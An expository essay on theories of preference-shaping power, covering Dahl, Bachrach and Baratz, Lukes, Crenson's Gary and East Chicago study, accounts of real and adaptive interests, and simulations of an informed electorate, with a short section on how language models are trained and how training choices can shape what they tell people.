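# Preference-shaping power, real interests and AI persuasion

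## Three ways of having power over people

Preference-shaping power is the ability to secure people's compliance by shaping what they believe and want. Its holder does not need to threaten or outvote anyone, because people already want what suits the holder. The best-known account is by the social theorist Steven Lukes, in *Power* (2005), a book whose central essay first appeared in 1974. Lukes argued that power works best where it is hardest to observe. People who have learned to accept their position do not complain about it, so an observer who looks for complaints finds none. His critics replied that such an observer cannot tell domination from agreement. The dispute now extends to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. People consult them about politics, health and their private lives, and companies train them to answer in some ways rather than others.

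### Winning decisions and controlling the agenda

Lukes was joining an American argument about who really governs. In the 1950s the sociologists C. Wright Mills and Floyd Hunter described rule by a small elite, Mills in the whole country and Hunter in one large city. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, complained that neither had examined actual decisions. He wanted to see who won when the supposed elite preferred one thing and other groups preferred another. *Who Governs?* (1961), his study of New Haven, examined urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and found that different people prevailed in each.

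Dahl had already supplied a definition. A has power over B, wrote Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, since they were going to keep right anyway. A policeman who sends the same traffic down a side street does have power. Dahl put numbers on the idea with a student called Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his teacher politely asks him to read it, the chance stays at one in a hundred. If the teacher threatens to fail him, it rises to 99 in a hundred. The amount of power, which Dahl called M, is the difference:

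M = P(Jones reads, given the threat) − P(Jones reads, given no threat) = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98

When the two probabilities are equal, M is zero and there is no power, even if Jones's conduct suits his teacher. M can also be negative, as when a father's request to mow the lawn reliably makes his son go swimming instead. The second term in the subtraction is the baseline, which is what a person would have done or wanted without the influence. Much of the difficulty in the subject arises because nobody can observe this baseline directly in the person who was influenced.

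Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that a researcher who counts victories sees only the questions that came up for decision. People also have power when they sustain values and procedures that keep awkward questions from coming up. In New Haven, for instance, a citizens' commission had never vetoed the mayor's proposals. Dahl took this as a sign that the commission was weak, but it might as easily mean that the mayor proposed nothing the commission would dislike. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Bachrach and Baratz used the term "nondecision-making" for confining decisions to safe issues by manipulating a community's values, myths and institutions. As they spelled out in a later book, they still required somebody to have a grievance, even if only a private one that a researcher has to uncover. If nobody has one, the researcher must presume that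 people agree.

### Forming what people want

Lukes thought that this presumption ruled out, by definition, the most important case. A can get B to act against B's wishes, but A can also shape those wishes, and Lukes asked whether that was not "the supreme exercise of power". Control of information, the mass media and ordinary upbringing can all shape what people want. People might then accept their place because they could imagine no other, thought it natural, or believed that God had ordained it. He called this the third dimension of power, after decisions and agendas. The blog essay *Lukes on power* objects that "dimensions" is the wrong word, since these are more like tools in a kit than axes of measurement. That seems right, though the argument depends little on the metaphor.

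Dahl himself wrote in *Who Governs?* that leaders shape preferences as well as respond to them. In *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Baldwin points out that Lukes has since conceded that Dahl's 1957 definition is broad enough to cover all three cases. Baldwin sees the dispute as mostly about method, meaning where researchers should look and what they should count.

Lukes's definition differs from Dahl's mainly in referring to B's interests. In 1974 he wrote that A exercises power over B "when A affects B in a manner contrary to ...". Anyone who applies this definition has to say what B's interests are as well as establish a baseline.

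The word "affects" implies a baseline, which is what B would have wanted or done without A. If A and B are in open conflict, the baseline is known because B asked for something else and did not get it. If B is content, there is no such record. Lukes accepted that the researcher must then find other grounds for saying what B would have wanted, and must also identify how A prevented B from wanting it. He also considered cases in which two influences are at work and either would have been enough. Removing one leaves B's behaviour unchanged, so Dahl's subtraction gives zero for each, although together they changed B. Lukes was willing to say that both exercised power, while granting that neither made a difference given the other.

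The 1974 definition refers to B's interests because a baseline alone does not distinguish domination from help. A teacher who gives a pupil a liking for algebra and a doctor who talks a patient out of smoking have both changed what someone wants. Both exercise power by Dahl's test, but not by the 1974 definition, because neither acts against the other person's interests. Applying that definition therefore requires knowing what is good for B when B's own stated wants are in doubt, and this is the most disputed part of the theory.

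In 2005 Lukes called his definition a mistake, at least as a definition of power in general, because power is a capacity that its holder may never use, and powerful people can advance the interests of others. He had defined only one kind of power, securing compliance to domination. Baldwin, following Dahl, would go further and define power and interests separately, so that a researcher first finds out whether A changed B and then asks whether the change was bad for B. Nothing is lost by this separation, and it is practical because researchers can answer the first question with an experiment, while the second always needs some further argument about what is good for people.

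Lukes calls the situation of the contented B latent conflict. It differs from the hidden grievances that interested Bachrach and Baratz. Tenants who resent their landlord but keep quiet have a grievance that a patient interviewer could discover. In a latent conflict the tenants have no grievance, but Lukes claims that their wants would clash with the landlord's if they became aware of their own interests, which may never happen. He insisted that this was still an empirical claim, which evidence could support or refute. The political scientist Raymond Wolfinger objected that when people do not behave as a theory says they would if left to themselves, either somebody has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong. He saw no way to decide which. Lukes answered that difficulty in proving power does not prove its absence, which is true but does not provide a way to detect it.

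### Clean air in Gary and East Chicago

To show that this could be done, Lukes cited Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Crenson asked why some American cities took up air pollution as a political issue much later than others. Differences in pollution levels or population did not explain the delay by themselves, so he compared East Chicago and Gary, neighbouring cities in Indiana that were equally polluted and had similar inhabitants. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962.

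Gary had a strong party organisation and depended for its prosperity on one company, US Steel, which had built the town. East Chicago had several steel companies and, when it passed its ordinance, no strong party. In Crenson's account, as Lukes reports it, US Steel kept air pollution out of Gary's politics for a long time without doing anything. Its reputation was enough, because others anticipated how it would react. When activists did press the matter, executives agreed that the air was terrible but took no position. One activist later saw this evasiveness as a decisive obstacle and wished there had been a fight. The issue eventually surfaced largely because the state or federal government threatened to act. Crenson found that US Steel still influenced the content of Gary's ordinance, although its managers had seldom intervened in the deliberations.

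Crenson then tested the pattern with interviews of political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution tended to get less political attention where industry had a reputation for power, and also where business growth was a leading local topic. Part of Crenson's explanation was that the costs of a clean-up fall on a few firms, which resist hard, while the benefits are spread so thinly that few people campaign for them. The correlations were low. Lukes notes that most lay between 0.20 and 0.40, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, and that the highest was 0.61. By his own estimate, the data gave Crenson's hypotheses only weak support.

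The comparison is still good evidence about agendas. East Chicago provides a baseline that can't be found by studying the silent town alone, since similar people breathing similar air got their ordinance thirteen years sooner. But two towns are a small sample, and these two differed in their party politics as well as in who owned the mills.

The case provides much less evidence about whether power shaped what people wanted. Activists in Gary said they wanted clean air, but their grievance got nowhere, a pattern Bachrach and Baratz had already described. Lukes himself placed the study on the border between the second and third dimensions. Crenson suggested that local institutions and leaders may influence "what people choose to care about", but he interviewed leaders, whose answers cannot establish what ordinary residents wanted, let alone whether US Steel had shaped those wants. Lukes assumed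 here that people would rather not be poisoned, and he repeatedly added the condition that clean air must not put them out of work.

Baldwin objects that the proviso "goes to the heart of the matter". A steelworker has an interest in his wages as well as his lungs, and the comparison cannot rule out that he weighed the two and decided to keep quiet. A worker in a town with one large employer had more reason to fear for his job than one in a town with several, so the difference Crenson used to explain Gary's silence could also have made silence prudent. A worker who reasoned this way may have been under heavy pressure, but nobody had changed what he wanted. To show that somebody had, a researcher would need to know, at more than one date, how residents ranked air against wages and what they thought a clean-up would cost.

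### What changes when a preference changes

A preference is a person's ranking of options. Lukes treats preferences as standing dispositions to choose some states of affairs over others. He also cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who doubts that our choices come from anything so orderly. Sunstein sees a disordered mix of aspirations, moods, habits and responses to social norms, which leads people to choose differently in different settings. If he is right, a person's answer to a survey question may change only because the setting did.

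A ranking can also change for different reasons. A Gary resident who used to favour smoke controls might now oppose them because his factual beliefs have changed. He wants the same things as before but has come to believe that the mill would close. His values might have changed instead, so that he holds the same beliefs but now puts the town's growth above its health. Or his tastes might have changed, because he has lived with the smoke for so long that he no longer minds the smell. A pollster who asked him only about the ordinance would record the same answer in each case. But the company's accounts could show him that he was wrong about the mill closing, while no document could show him in the same way that he was wrong to stop minding the smell.

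The means of influence also matter. To persuade someone is to change their mind by offering reasons they can inspect and reject. To manipulate someone is to influence them by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. A doctor who shows the resident figures on lung disease, and says where they come from, is persuading him. A manager who tells him about a made-up plan to shut the mill is manipulating him, even though the claim is presented in the form of an argument.

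Theorists of power have found manipulation and rational persuasion hard to classify. Bachrach and Baratz classed manipulation with force, reasoning that its target has no choice about what to do, whereas a person who faces a threat can still refuse. Lukes was inclined to say both that rational persuasion is a form of power and that it isn't. The persuader causes someone to think something new, but that person accepts the reasons independently, so the reasons seem responsible rather than the persuader. He saw no way of resolving this. Manipulation can also benefit its target, as when a parent tricks a child into taking medicine, and rational persuasion can do harm, as when an honest argument leads someone to accept a bad bargain.

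### How a language model is trained

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, using calculations that involve billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first have it predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of books, web pages and other writing, while an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce its errors. The model can then continue almost any text in almost any voice, but it is not yet a dependable assistant. In the next stage, called post-training, developers give it examples of good answers to imitate. They also ask people to compare alternative answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. Other AI models now do part of this rating, often by applying written principles, and a program can check whether answers work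 in mathematics or computer code. Once the model is in service, the company that runs it, or a business that builds a product on it, can add standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that users usually do not see. People therefore choose the texts, examples, rating standards and standing instructions, and any of these choices can affect how the model describes a disputed matter to everyone who asks about it.

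## What counts as a person's real interests

Suppose a steelworker in Gary in the 1950s never complained about the smoke. Under Lukes's 1974 definition, whether US Steel had power over him depends partly on whether clean air was in his interests even though he did not ask for it. Theorists have based their answers on what he wants, what he would want in other circumstances, what any human being needs, or his position in the economy. They also disagree about who is entitled to judge what is good for him.

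### Wants, needs and well-being

On the simplest account, a person's interests are whatever he prefers. The political scientist Nelson Polsby, an ally of Dahl, defended this view in *Community Power and Political Theory* (1963). If workers and managers agree about something, their interests are in harmony, and Polsby thought it perverse to maintain otherwise. This account is attractive because nobody can overrule a worker about his own life. But it also implies that anyone who completely succeeds in changing a person's wants has, by definition, not acted against that person's interests.

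In 1974 Lukes tried to keep the worker as the judge of his own interests while changing the conditions under which he judges them. On this account, people's real interests are what they would choose "under conditions of relative autonomy", meaning above all free from the power in question.

Other accounts do not depend on preference. Almost any life requires health, enough food, shelter and physical safety. Lukes calls these welfare interests. Smoke that damages the steelworker's lungs harms his welfare interests even if he has stopped minding it. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the idea in terms of capabilities, which are the things a person is really able to do and be. A capability is an opportunity, so a person who fasts by choice still has the capability to be well nourished, while a person who cannot get food does not. Nussbaum argues in *Women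 and Human Development* (2000) that people from very different cultures could agree on a list of central capabilities, including the ability to plan one's own life.

In his 2005 edition Lukes leaned towards this view. He described domination as making people less free to live as their "nature and judgment" dictate. The phrase is Spinoza's, and Lukes offered restricted capabilities as one way to give it a definite meaning. He also distinguished welfare, the conditions for having a worthwhile life, from well-being, the content of that life. A person's preferences can conflict with his well-being, as when a drinker prefers a life he recognises as bad for him.

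Welfare and well-being can conflict. Some Christians refuse life-saving treatment because they believe accepting it would damn them. Staying alive is in their welfare interest, but their deepest aim is salvation. Lukes raises this case and offers no rule for deciding which interest is real. A list of capabilities doesn't settle the question either, since the believers may agree that health matters and still rank it below obedience to God.

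### False consciousness

Marxists have usually derived people's interests from their class. On this view, workers have an interest in ending exploitation because they are workers, and those who do not see this suffer from false consciousness. Marx never used that phrase, but his collaborator Friedrich Engels used it in an 1893 letter about thinkers who do not know the real motives behind their own ideas. The Hungarian philosopher György Lukács gave it a wider meaning in *History and Class Consciousness* (1923). He "imputed" to a class the thoughts that would be rational for people in its position in production. These were neither the sum nor the average of what its members thought, so workers' stated opinions could not disprove his account.

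The Italian communist Antonio Gramsci based his account more closely on what workers did. He thought they held two conceptions of the world, one that they borrowed from the classes above them and expressed in words, and another that appeared only occasionally, when they acted together. Other writers in this tradition doubt that so many people could be mistaken for so long. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argues that an ideology can guide people's daily lives only if it expresses their interests, and that mass delusion does not last. In his view, wage-earners consent to capitalism because they can improve their material conditions within it, and they withdraw their consent when they no longer can.

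*How Are Ideologies False?* (Leiter, 2025) reconstructs Marx's idea of ideology as beliefs that are both false and against the interests of the people who hold them. It separates mistakes about what is good for a person in itself from mistakes about how to get it. A steelworker who opposes smoke controls only because he wrongly expects them to close the mill is mistaken about means, and facts can correct him. If he thinks obeying his employer is good in itself, anyone who calls him mistaken needs an argument about how people should live. Claims of false consciousness are therefore much easier to defend when they concern means.

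Lukes kept the phrase "false consciousness" in 2005 but used it only for the effect of a power to mislead. Examples of this power include censorship, disinformation, and teaching people that an arrangement somebody made is natural. He added that such power is never more than partly effective. The philosopher Susan Bordo points out that women who diet or have cosmetic surgery often understand very well which standards they are meeting and what they gain by meeting them. So a person can be mistaken about where a standard came from and still deal with it shrewdly.

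### Taking the power away in thought

The relative-autonomy test of 1974 was supposed to identify people's real interests from evidence. Lukes tried it on a hard case, the Indian caste system, which outsiders had often seen as a genuine consensus on values different from their own.

The researcher first identifies the power, here the hold of the higher castes over the work, worship and standing of the lower, and then asks what the lower castes would want without it. Nobody can observe this directly, so the evidence has to come from moments when such a hold weakened. Gramsci had pointed to the French Revolution, which broke the Church's contact with its followers and led enormous numbers of them to leave it. Lukes added the reaction of Czechs when Communist controls relaxed in 1968. In normal times, a researcher can watch what people do when they see a chance to leave a subordinate position.

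The sociologist M. N. Srinivas found that lower castes often took chances to rise. As they grew richer, they gave up meat and alcohol and adopted the rites of the Brahmins, the highest caste, and could move up within a generation or two. People who try to rise within a hierarchy may still accept it, but Lukes replied that these castes were acting against a doctrine everyone professed, which held that rank was hereditary and unchangeable. He saw stronger evidence in the large numbers of Untouchables, the people at the bottom, who had converted to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which promised equality. He granted that evidence of this kind is never conclusive.

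A researcher has to identify the power before knowing whether it has shaped anyone's wants. One test is whether people had a genuine choice, and if they had none, their preferences are taken to be under the influence of power. Baumann and Cramer (2017), in *Power, Soft or Deep?*, call this test circular, because people are said to have had no genuine choice if they were under the influence of power. This is a fair complaint about "autonomy" in general, but it has less force when a researcher can identify a specific power by other means, such as records of who owned the land or who could punish whom.

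Removing that power leaves all the others in place, which is the most damaging difficulty. The sociologist Ted Benton asked how anyone could know that B, once free of A, was not under the influence of a third party, C. The historical examples support his point. Many French revolutionaries campaigned against Christianity rather than leaving Catholics alone to think. Untouchables who converted left one set of religious teachers and joined another. A researcher could try to remove C as well, and then D, but people get their language and most of their ideas of a good life from others, so a person with no influences left would have little to want. Alan Bradshaw, an early critic, said that this procedure leads towards a "ridiculously barren, asocial arena".

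It is also unclear at what point in the past the researcher should imagine the power vanishing. If it vanishes this morning, people still have the habits and beliefs they acquired under it. If it vanishes before they were born, they grow up differently, and Benton doubted that the resulting wishes would belong to the same people.

Even if we knew exactly what people would want without a given influence, we might not know their interests. In the earlier example of the doctor who talks a patient out of smoking, the patient would go on smoking without the doctor, so a researcher who applied the test literally would conclude that smoking was in his real interest. The researcher could instead remove the influence of tobacco advertising and keep the doctor's, but that choice depends on a view about which influences are bad for people.

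In *Nobody to Shoot?*, a later dialogue on power and social structure, Hayward and Lukes still conflate what people would want with what is good for them. They claim that, without the power, people would have thought and acted differently, "in accordance with their 'real' interests".

The pace of change is also hard to interpret. People who revolt as soon as the police withdraw may have resented their rulers all along, which the political scientist James Scott thinks is the usual case. If so, they were only pretending to agree, and nobody had shaped their wants. If people change their minds over years, it is more plausible that they were once sincere, but new influences have also had years to shape their wants.

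### The fox and the grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster offers a more specific idea about damaged wants. In the fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. Wanting what one cannot have is uncomfortable, so the fox's desire adjusts to his options without his awareness. He has not learned anything about the grapes. Nor has he deliberately trained himself to want less, as Stoic and Buddhist philosophers recommend, which Elster considers compatible with autonomy. Two foxes could therefore be equally indifferent to grapes while only one has an adaptive preference, depending on how each became indifferent.

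Adapting one's wants to one's surroundings is not a fault in itself. Baumann and Cramer observe that people who live near mountains are more likely to enjoy skiing, and that all preferences are adaptive to some degree. Someone who criticizes a particular preference has to explain what was wrong with the surroundings or with the way the person adapted to them.

Elster did not think that his idea of sour grapes supported Lukes, because the fox deceives himself rather than being deceived by a ruler. Resignation may suit rulers, but that does not show that they produced it. Elster also doubted that they could produce it on purpose, because he counted it among the states of mind that come about only as by-products of something else. Lukes saw no reason why rulers could not instil resignation deliberately, and he did not think that power had to be deliberate anyway. He cited John Stuart Mill's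 *The Subjection of Women* (1869), which described how Victorian girls learned from their earliest years that submission was the ideal of their sex, and how, as adults, they could obtain almost everything they valued only through a husband. Elster is right that benefiting from resignation does not prove having caused it, but people with power can lead many others to stop wanting something by putting it out of their reach, even if they never consider what those others want.

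Sen's best-known illustration is a survey from 1944, the year after the great famine in Bengal. About 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5 per cent of widows said so, although women were considerably worse off in health and nutrition. Lukes reports that Sen took this as quiet acceptance of deprivation. The survey is good evidence that people's reports about themselves can differ widely from their actual condition. It is weaker evidence about what the widows wanted, because they may have wanted better health as much as anyone but thought it pointless or improper to complain to a stranger.

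Nussbaum drew on conversations with Indian women. One had an alcoholic husband who beat her, and she had no sense that he was wronging her. Another carried heavy loads at a brick kiln where only men could learn skilled work and be promoted, and she considered this natural. Nussbaum attributed such attitudes to lifelong socialization and lack of information. She also described women's development groups in Andhra Pradesh, whose members quickly stopped believing in traditions of deference they had once thought good. Nussbaum argued that if a woman has no schooling, no property rights and no legal way to divorce, her approval of self-denial should not be treated as final.

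Lukes considered the groups compelling evidence, provided that no "third source" was pressuring their members. This condition is hard to meet, because the organisers of a development group hope for a certain result. Still, a woman who has lived under the old rules and then seen an alternative can compare the two as she could not before, so her later judgement deserves more weight.

The philosopher Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that when a woman accepts a bad arrangement, outsiders are too quick to infer that she does not value herself or cannot choose for herself. She may be making a reasonable bargain. For example, a wife might put up with seclusion because it secures her husband's support and his family's protection, and no job open to her would feed her children. She can dislike seclusion and still judge, correctly, that refusing it would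 leave her worse off. Her choice is then evidence about her options, and if they improved, she might choose differently without any change in her values.

Khader still uses the idea of adaptive preferences, but only for preferences that are incompatible with a basically flourishing life, that people formed in bad conditions and that they would probably give up in better ones. She thinks outsiders should identify these preferences by deliberating with the people who hold them. Her objection is strong because it requires critics to ask what a person thinks she is getting in exchange.

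### Who is entitled to judge

Polsby's main complaint was that nobody could test claims about real interests. If an analyst can assign interests to a class and attribute any member's disagreement to false class consciousness, nothing the members do can count against the theory. This objection is sound against Lukács but weaker against the relative-autonomy test, which commits researchers to predictions. If Untouchables had ignored every opportunity to leave the caste system, Lukes would have had to count that against his view that their acceptance was imposed. But the test only predicts what people would do, and no observation could establish that health matters more than salvation.

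Other critics thought that the analyst was using his or her own values to decide what people's real interests were. Bradshaw accused Lukes of using a Marxian notion "in a very non-Marxist way". Marxists could at least derive workers' interests from a theory of history, and without that theory the notion seemed to have no foundation. The political scientist Colin Hay found this view condescending. As he described it, ordinary people are dupes who cannot see their true interests, while an enlightened academic in an ivory tower can.

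Lukes accepted some of this, agreeing that Marxists had thought too much about class and that many had been dogmatic. But he insisted that anyone who believes power can shape wants must be prepared to judge those wants from outside. He had also said openly since 1974 that every view of power rests on some view of what is good for people, including the view that interests are just preferences. This answers the charge that he hid his own values in the theory, but it gives a reader with different values no reason to accept them. Dowding (2006), in *Three‐Dimensional Power*, offers a different defence. People do not have privileged access to the reasons for their own actions, so an observer can sometimes explain their behaviour in terms they would not recognise. This weakens the assumption that the person concerned always knows best, but it does not show that the academic knows better.

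Benton's objection was about politics as much as knowledge. In *'Objective' Interests and the Sociology of Power* (1981), he described a paradox of emancipation. Socialists hoped that oppressed people would free themselves, but they also held that the existing order had distorted those people's wishes. Respecting the wishes would change nothing, while overriding them would mean that somebody else was doing the freeing. The paradox is real for a party that claims to know in advance what workers will want once they are free. It is less troubling for someone who changes the conditions and lets people decide for themselves what they want. A campaign for girls' schooling or a right to divorce gives women more options, and they remain free to keep the traditions they had. But outsiders still have to decide which options to add, and some will make the old way of life harder to sustain for people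 who sincerely prefer it.

Lukes considered the related worry about paternalism in 1974, when he asked whether A could exercise power over B in B's own real interests. One answer was that everyone has a real interest in autonomy, so control over an unwilling person can never be in that person's interests. He was attracted to this answer but thought it would count almost all influence as power. He preferred to say that A may have power over B for a time, and that this power ends once B recognises that A was right. He saw that a tyrant could use the same argument, so he required that B, not A, identify B's interests. This safeguard works only if B eventually has a real chance to say that A was wrong. In 2005 he added that recognising such power is not in itself a licence to interfere, and pointed out that Mill, whom few would call illiberal, had relied on the idea when writing about women.

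Lukes's largest concession in 2005 was that people have many interests, which can conflict and differ in kind. His 1974 essay had treated each party as having a single set. He also gave up the search for a definitive list and said that what counts as a real interest depends on the researcher's purpose and methods, which the researcher must justify. Real interests might be material in a study of class compromise and central capabilities in a study of secluded women. He now suggested that the best outcome for the steelworkers of Gary was to have both clean air and jobs, which would have required pollution controls across the United States so that no town lost work to another. The third edition, Lukes (2021), added chapters called "Domination and Consent" and "Exploring the Third Dimension".

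The 2005 position is easier to defend than the original one, but it settles fewer disputes. Two researchers could agree about everything that happened in Gary and everything its residents said, and still disagree about whether US Steel had dominated them, because one was studying the residents' wages and the other their health.

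## What people would want if they were better informed

One way to narrow that disagreement is to leave the decision to the residents of Gary but suppose that they knew more. On this view, a person's interests are their enlightened preferences, meaning what they would prefer if they were fully or much better informed. Like Lukes's relative-autonomy test, this standard depends on what someone would want under different conditions, but it adds knowledge rather than removing an influence. Researchers can give people facts far more easily than they can remove a steel company's influence. Philosophers have mostly asked whether the idea makes sense, while political scientists have tried to measure what informed people would want.

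### Advice from a better-informed self

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at moments when they can affect the desire, without anyone telling him what to want. Brandt expected this to weaken desires that rest on false beliefs, as well as desires that people pick up from parents or teachers and would never have formed from experience of the thing itself. For example, a boy whose family looked down on manual work might lose his aversion to it once he thought clearly about what the work is like.

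Vivid facts can also make people worse. Allan Gibbard pointed out in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that an honest official might start taking bribes if he dwelt on everything the money could buy.

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton argued that a person's good is what his fully informed self would want him to want, given his actual situation. He imagined a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse while clear fluids would help. A fully informed Lonnie, whom Railton called Lonnie-Plus, would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. What Lonnie-Plus would want for himself may be different, because the two selves have different needs. Lonnie-Plus has no use for a medical handbook, for example, but he would want Lonnie to consult one.

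Political theorists put more weight on experiencing the results. In a 1972 essay on interests in politics, William Connolly held that one policy is more in a person's interest than another if the person would choose its results after experiencing the results of both. In 1983, Jane Mansbridge defined interests as "the preferences that people would have if their information were perfect", a definition Althaus (2003) quotes in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*. Perfect information here includes the hindsight people would gain by living out the consequences of every option.

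Dahl came close to this view in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), where he wrote that a person's interest is whatever that person would choose with the fullest attainable understanding of the experiences each option would bring. Dahl, Lukes's original opponent, had therefore accepted that people's preferences and interests can differ. From this he drew a practical demand, which he called enlightened understanding, that citizens should have adequate and equal opportunities to find out, in the time before a decision, which choice would serve them best. A government can meet this demand, at least in part, by opening its records and paying for schools, without knowing what its citizens would conclude.

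### Whether one person could know every life

David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that the same facts can be presented in many ways, and that people respond differently to each. A film of an operation and a table of survival rates may both be accurate, yet a patient might refuse the operation after seeing the film and accept it after reading the table. Telling him to represent the facts vividly does not settle which version he should use, or what he would want if he knew the facts.

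David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) raises the difficulty that some knowledge of a life seems to come only from living it, so a fully informed adviser would have to live every available life. Gwern's essay *Against utilitarianism* describes two ways Sobel imagined this. In one, a serial adviser lives one life after another and remembers them all, but then the later lives are no longer the ones the actual person would lead. Sobel mentioned the Amish, who keep their distance from modern society. Someone who has already lived in a modern city cannot find out what Amish life is like for a person who has known nothing else.

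The order of the lives may also matter. A man who moves to Gary after ten years by the sea will probably mind the smoke more than one who starts in Gary, and the two might rank the towns differently even after living in both. Sobel's other adviser avoids this by forgetting each life before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. This adviser may have judged each life differently while living it. Somebody then has to decide how to weigh these verdicts, which the standard was supposed to make unnecessary.

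Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that people may have no reason to care what a fully informed version of themselves would want for them. Norlin (1995), reviewing her *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how this hurts them, her fully informed self would need empathy that she lacks, and so may want things for her that she doesn't care about. She is like someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself would order the chocolate pie.

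Rosati also doubted that the adviser could exist. She argued that a person must be sympathetic to fully appreciate a life of attention to others, and rather insensitive to fully appreciate a life of ignoring them. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

Defenders have mostly replied by requiring less of the adviser. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that the adviser is hard to imagine, not impossible, and that her arguments do not apply to a standard based on everything the person is capable of knowing. Gwern rejects the requirement that the adviser never make a mistake. He also cites a 2006 thesis by Stephen Campbell, which proposed that the adviser compare lives two at a time and accept a rough ranking, as people do in ordinary decisions. These replies work well for a choice between two smoke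 ordinances, which people can understand without becoming different people, but less well for a choice between religious and secular lives, or for a child's upbringing.

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) identifies a problem with defining people's interests as what they would want if they were better informed. We check a watch's battery because we want the watch to match the actual time, which does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no point in checking. Similarly, if a person's preferences determine what is good for them, it is unclear why their better-informed preferences should count for more. If those preferences are only evidence of what is good for them, then something else makes it good, and the theory does not explain what. Better-informed preferences are therefore more convincing as evidence about a person's interests than as a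 definition of them.

### Simulating an informed electorate

Political scientists ask the narrower question of how the public's survey answers or votes would change if everyone knew as much about politics as the best-informed citizens do. The gap in knowledge is large. Althaus scored Americans on 18 questions from a 1992 election survey, such as which party was more conservative and who nominates federal judges. The best-informed quarter averaged 15.6 correct answers and the worst-informed quarter 2.5.

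Well-informed people tend to be richer and better educated than everyone else, so their opinions alone are a poor guide to what an informed public would want. Larry Bartels proposed a way round this in *Uninformed votes* (1996), and Althaus later applied a similar method to opinions about policy. The researcher first gives each person in a survey a knowledge score, which Bartels based on interviewers' impressions and Althaus on quiz answers. The researcher then fits a regression, an equation that estimates how support for something varies with knowledge and with traits such as income, sex and race. The equation includes interactions, which let the relationship between knowledge and support differ between kinds of people. Finally, the researcher raises every knowledge score to the top of the scale, leaves the other traits unchanged, predicts each person's answer and averages the predictions.

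In an invented example, an electorate of workers and professionals votes on a single proposal. Workers are 70 per cent of voters, and 30 per cent of workers are informed. Professionals are the other 30 per cent of voters, and 70 per cent of professionals are informed.

| Group | Share of all voters | Support for the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed workers | 49% | 40% |
| Informed workers | 21% | 60% |
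| Uninformed professionals | 9% | 45% |
| Informed professionals | 21% | 35% |

If K is 1 for an informed voter and 0 for an uninformed one, and W is 1 for a worker and 0 for a professional, this equation reproduces the last column:

support = 0.45 − 0.10K − 0.05W + 0.30KW

The last term, the interaction, allows knowledge to affect workers and professionals differently. Informed workers are 20 points more favourable than uninformed ones, while informed professionals are 10 points less favourable than uninformed ones. Actual studies use many more traits and a curve that keeps predictions between 0 and 1, but they follow the same steps.

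Actual support is the average of the four groups, weighted by size:

0.49 × 40 + 0.21 × 60 + 0.09 × 45 + 0.21 × 35 = 43.6 per cent

To simulate an informed electorate, the researcher sets K to 1 for everyone. All workers now support the proposal at the rate of informed workers, and all professionals at the rate of informed professionals:

0.70 × 60 + 0.30 × 35 = 52.5 per cent

A poll of the informed voters alone gives a third answer. Informed workers and informed professionals each make up 21 per cent of the electorate, so such a poll counts them equally:

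(60 + 35) ÷ 2 = 47.5 per cent

The proposal therefore loses both an ordinary vote and a poll of informed voters, but it wins in the simulation. Actual support is the lowest of the three because most workers are uninformed, and uninformed workers favour the proposal much less than informed ones do. Informing them adds 9.8 points to total support, while informing the uninformed professionals subtracts only 0.9. The poll of informed voters shows less support than the simulation because half of the people in it are professionals, who make up less than a third of the electorate. The simulation weights the informed workers' opinion by the share of all workers in the electorate.

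### What the simulations found

Bartels applied the method to the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 to test two reasons why ignorance might do little harm. Voters might use shortcuts, such as party labels and endorsements, to choose as they would have with full information. Or their mistakes might cancel out, as the Marquis de Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem suggests. If each juror is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and all judge independently, a large majority is very likely to be right.

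Neither reason held up. On average, a voter's probability of choosing a given candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what *Uninformed votes* predicted for a fully informed voter with the same traits. Bartels later restated this result in *The Irrational Electorate*, saying that actual choices fell about halfway between fully informed votes and coin flips. Many errors canceled out, but the national result still differed from the simulated one by three points on average. Incumbents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. Condorcet's theorem does not rule this out, because millions of people can see the same advertisement or misunderstand the same fact.

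According to Bartels, Richard Lau and David Redlawsk applied a less demanding standard to the same elections and found that about 70 per cent of voters chose the candidate who best matched their own preferences. Their standard took voters' party loyalties and policy views as given. A voter whose views someone else had shaped would still count as voting correctly if he voted in line with those views, so a high score is not evidence against third-dimensional power.

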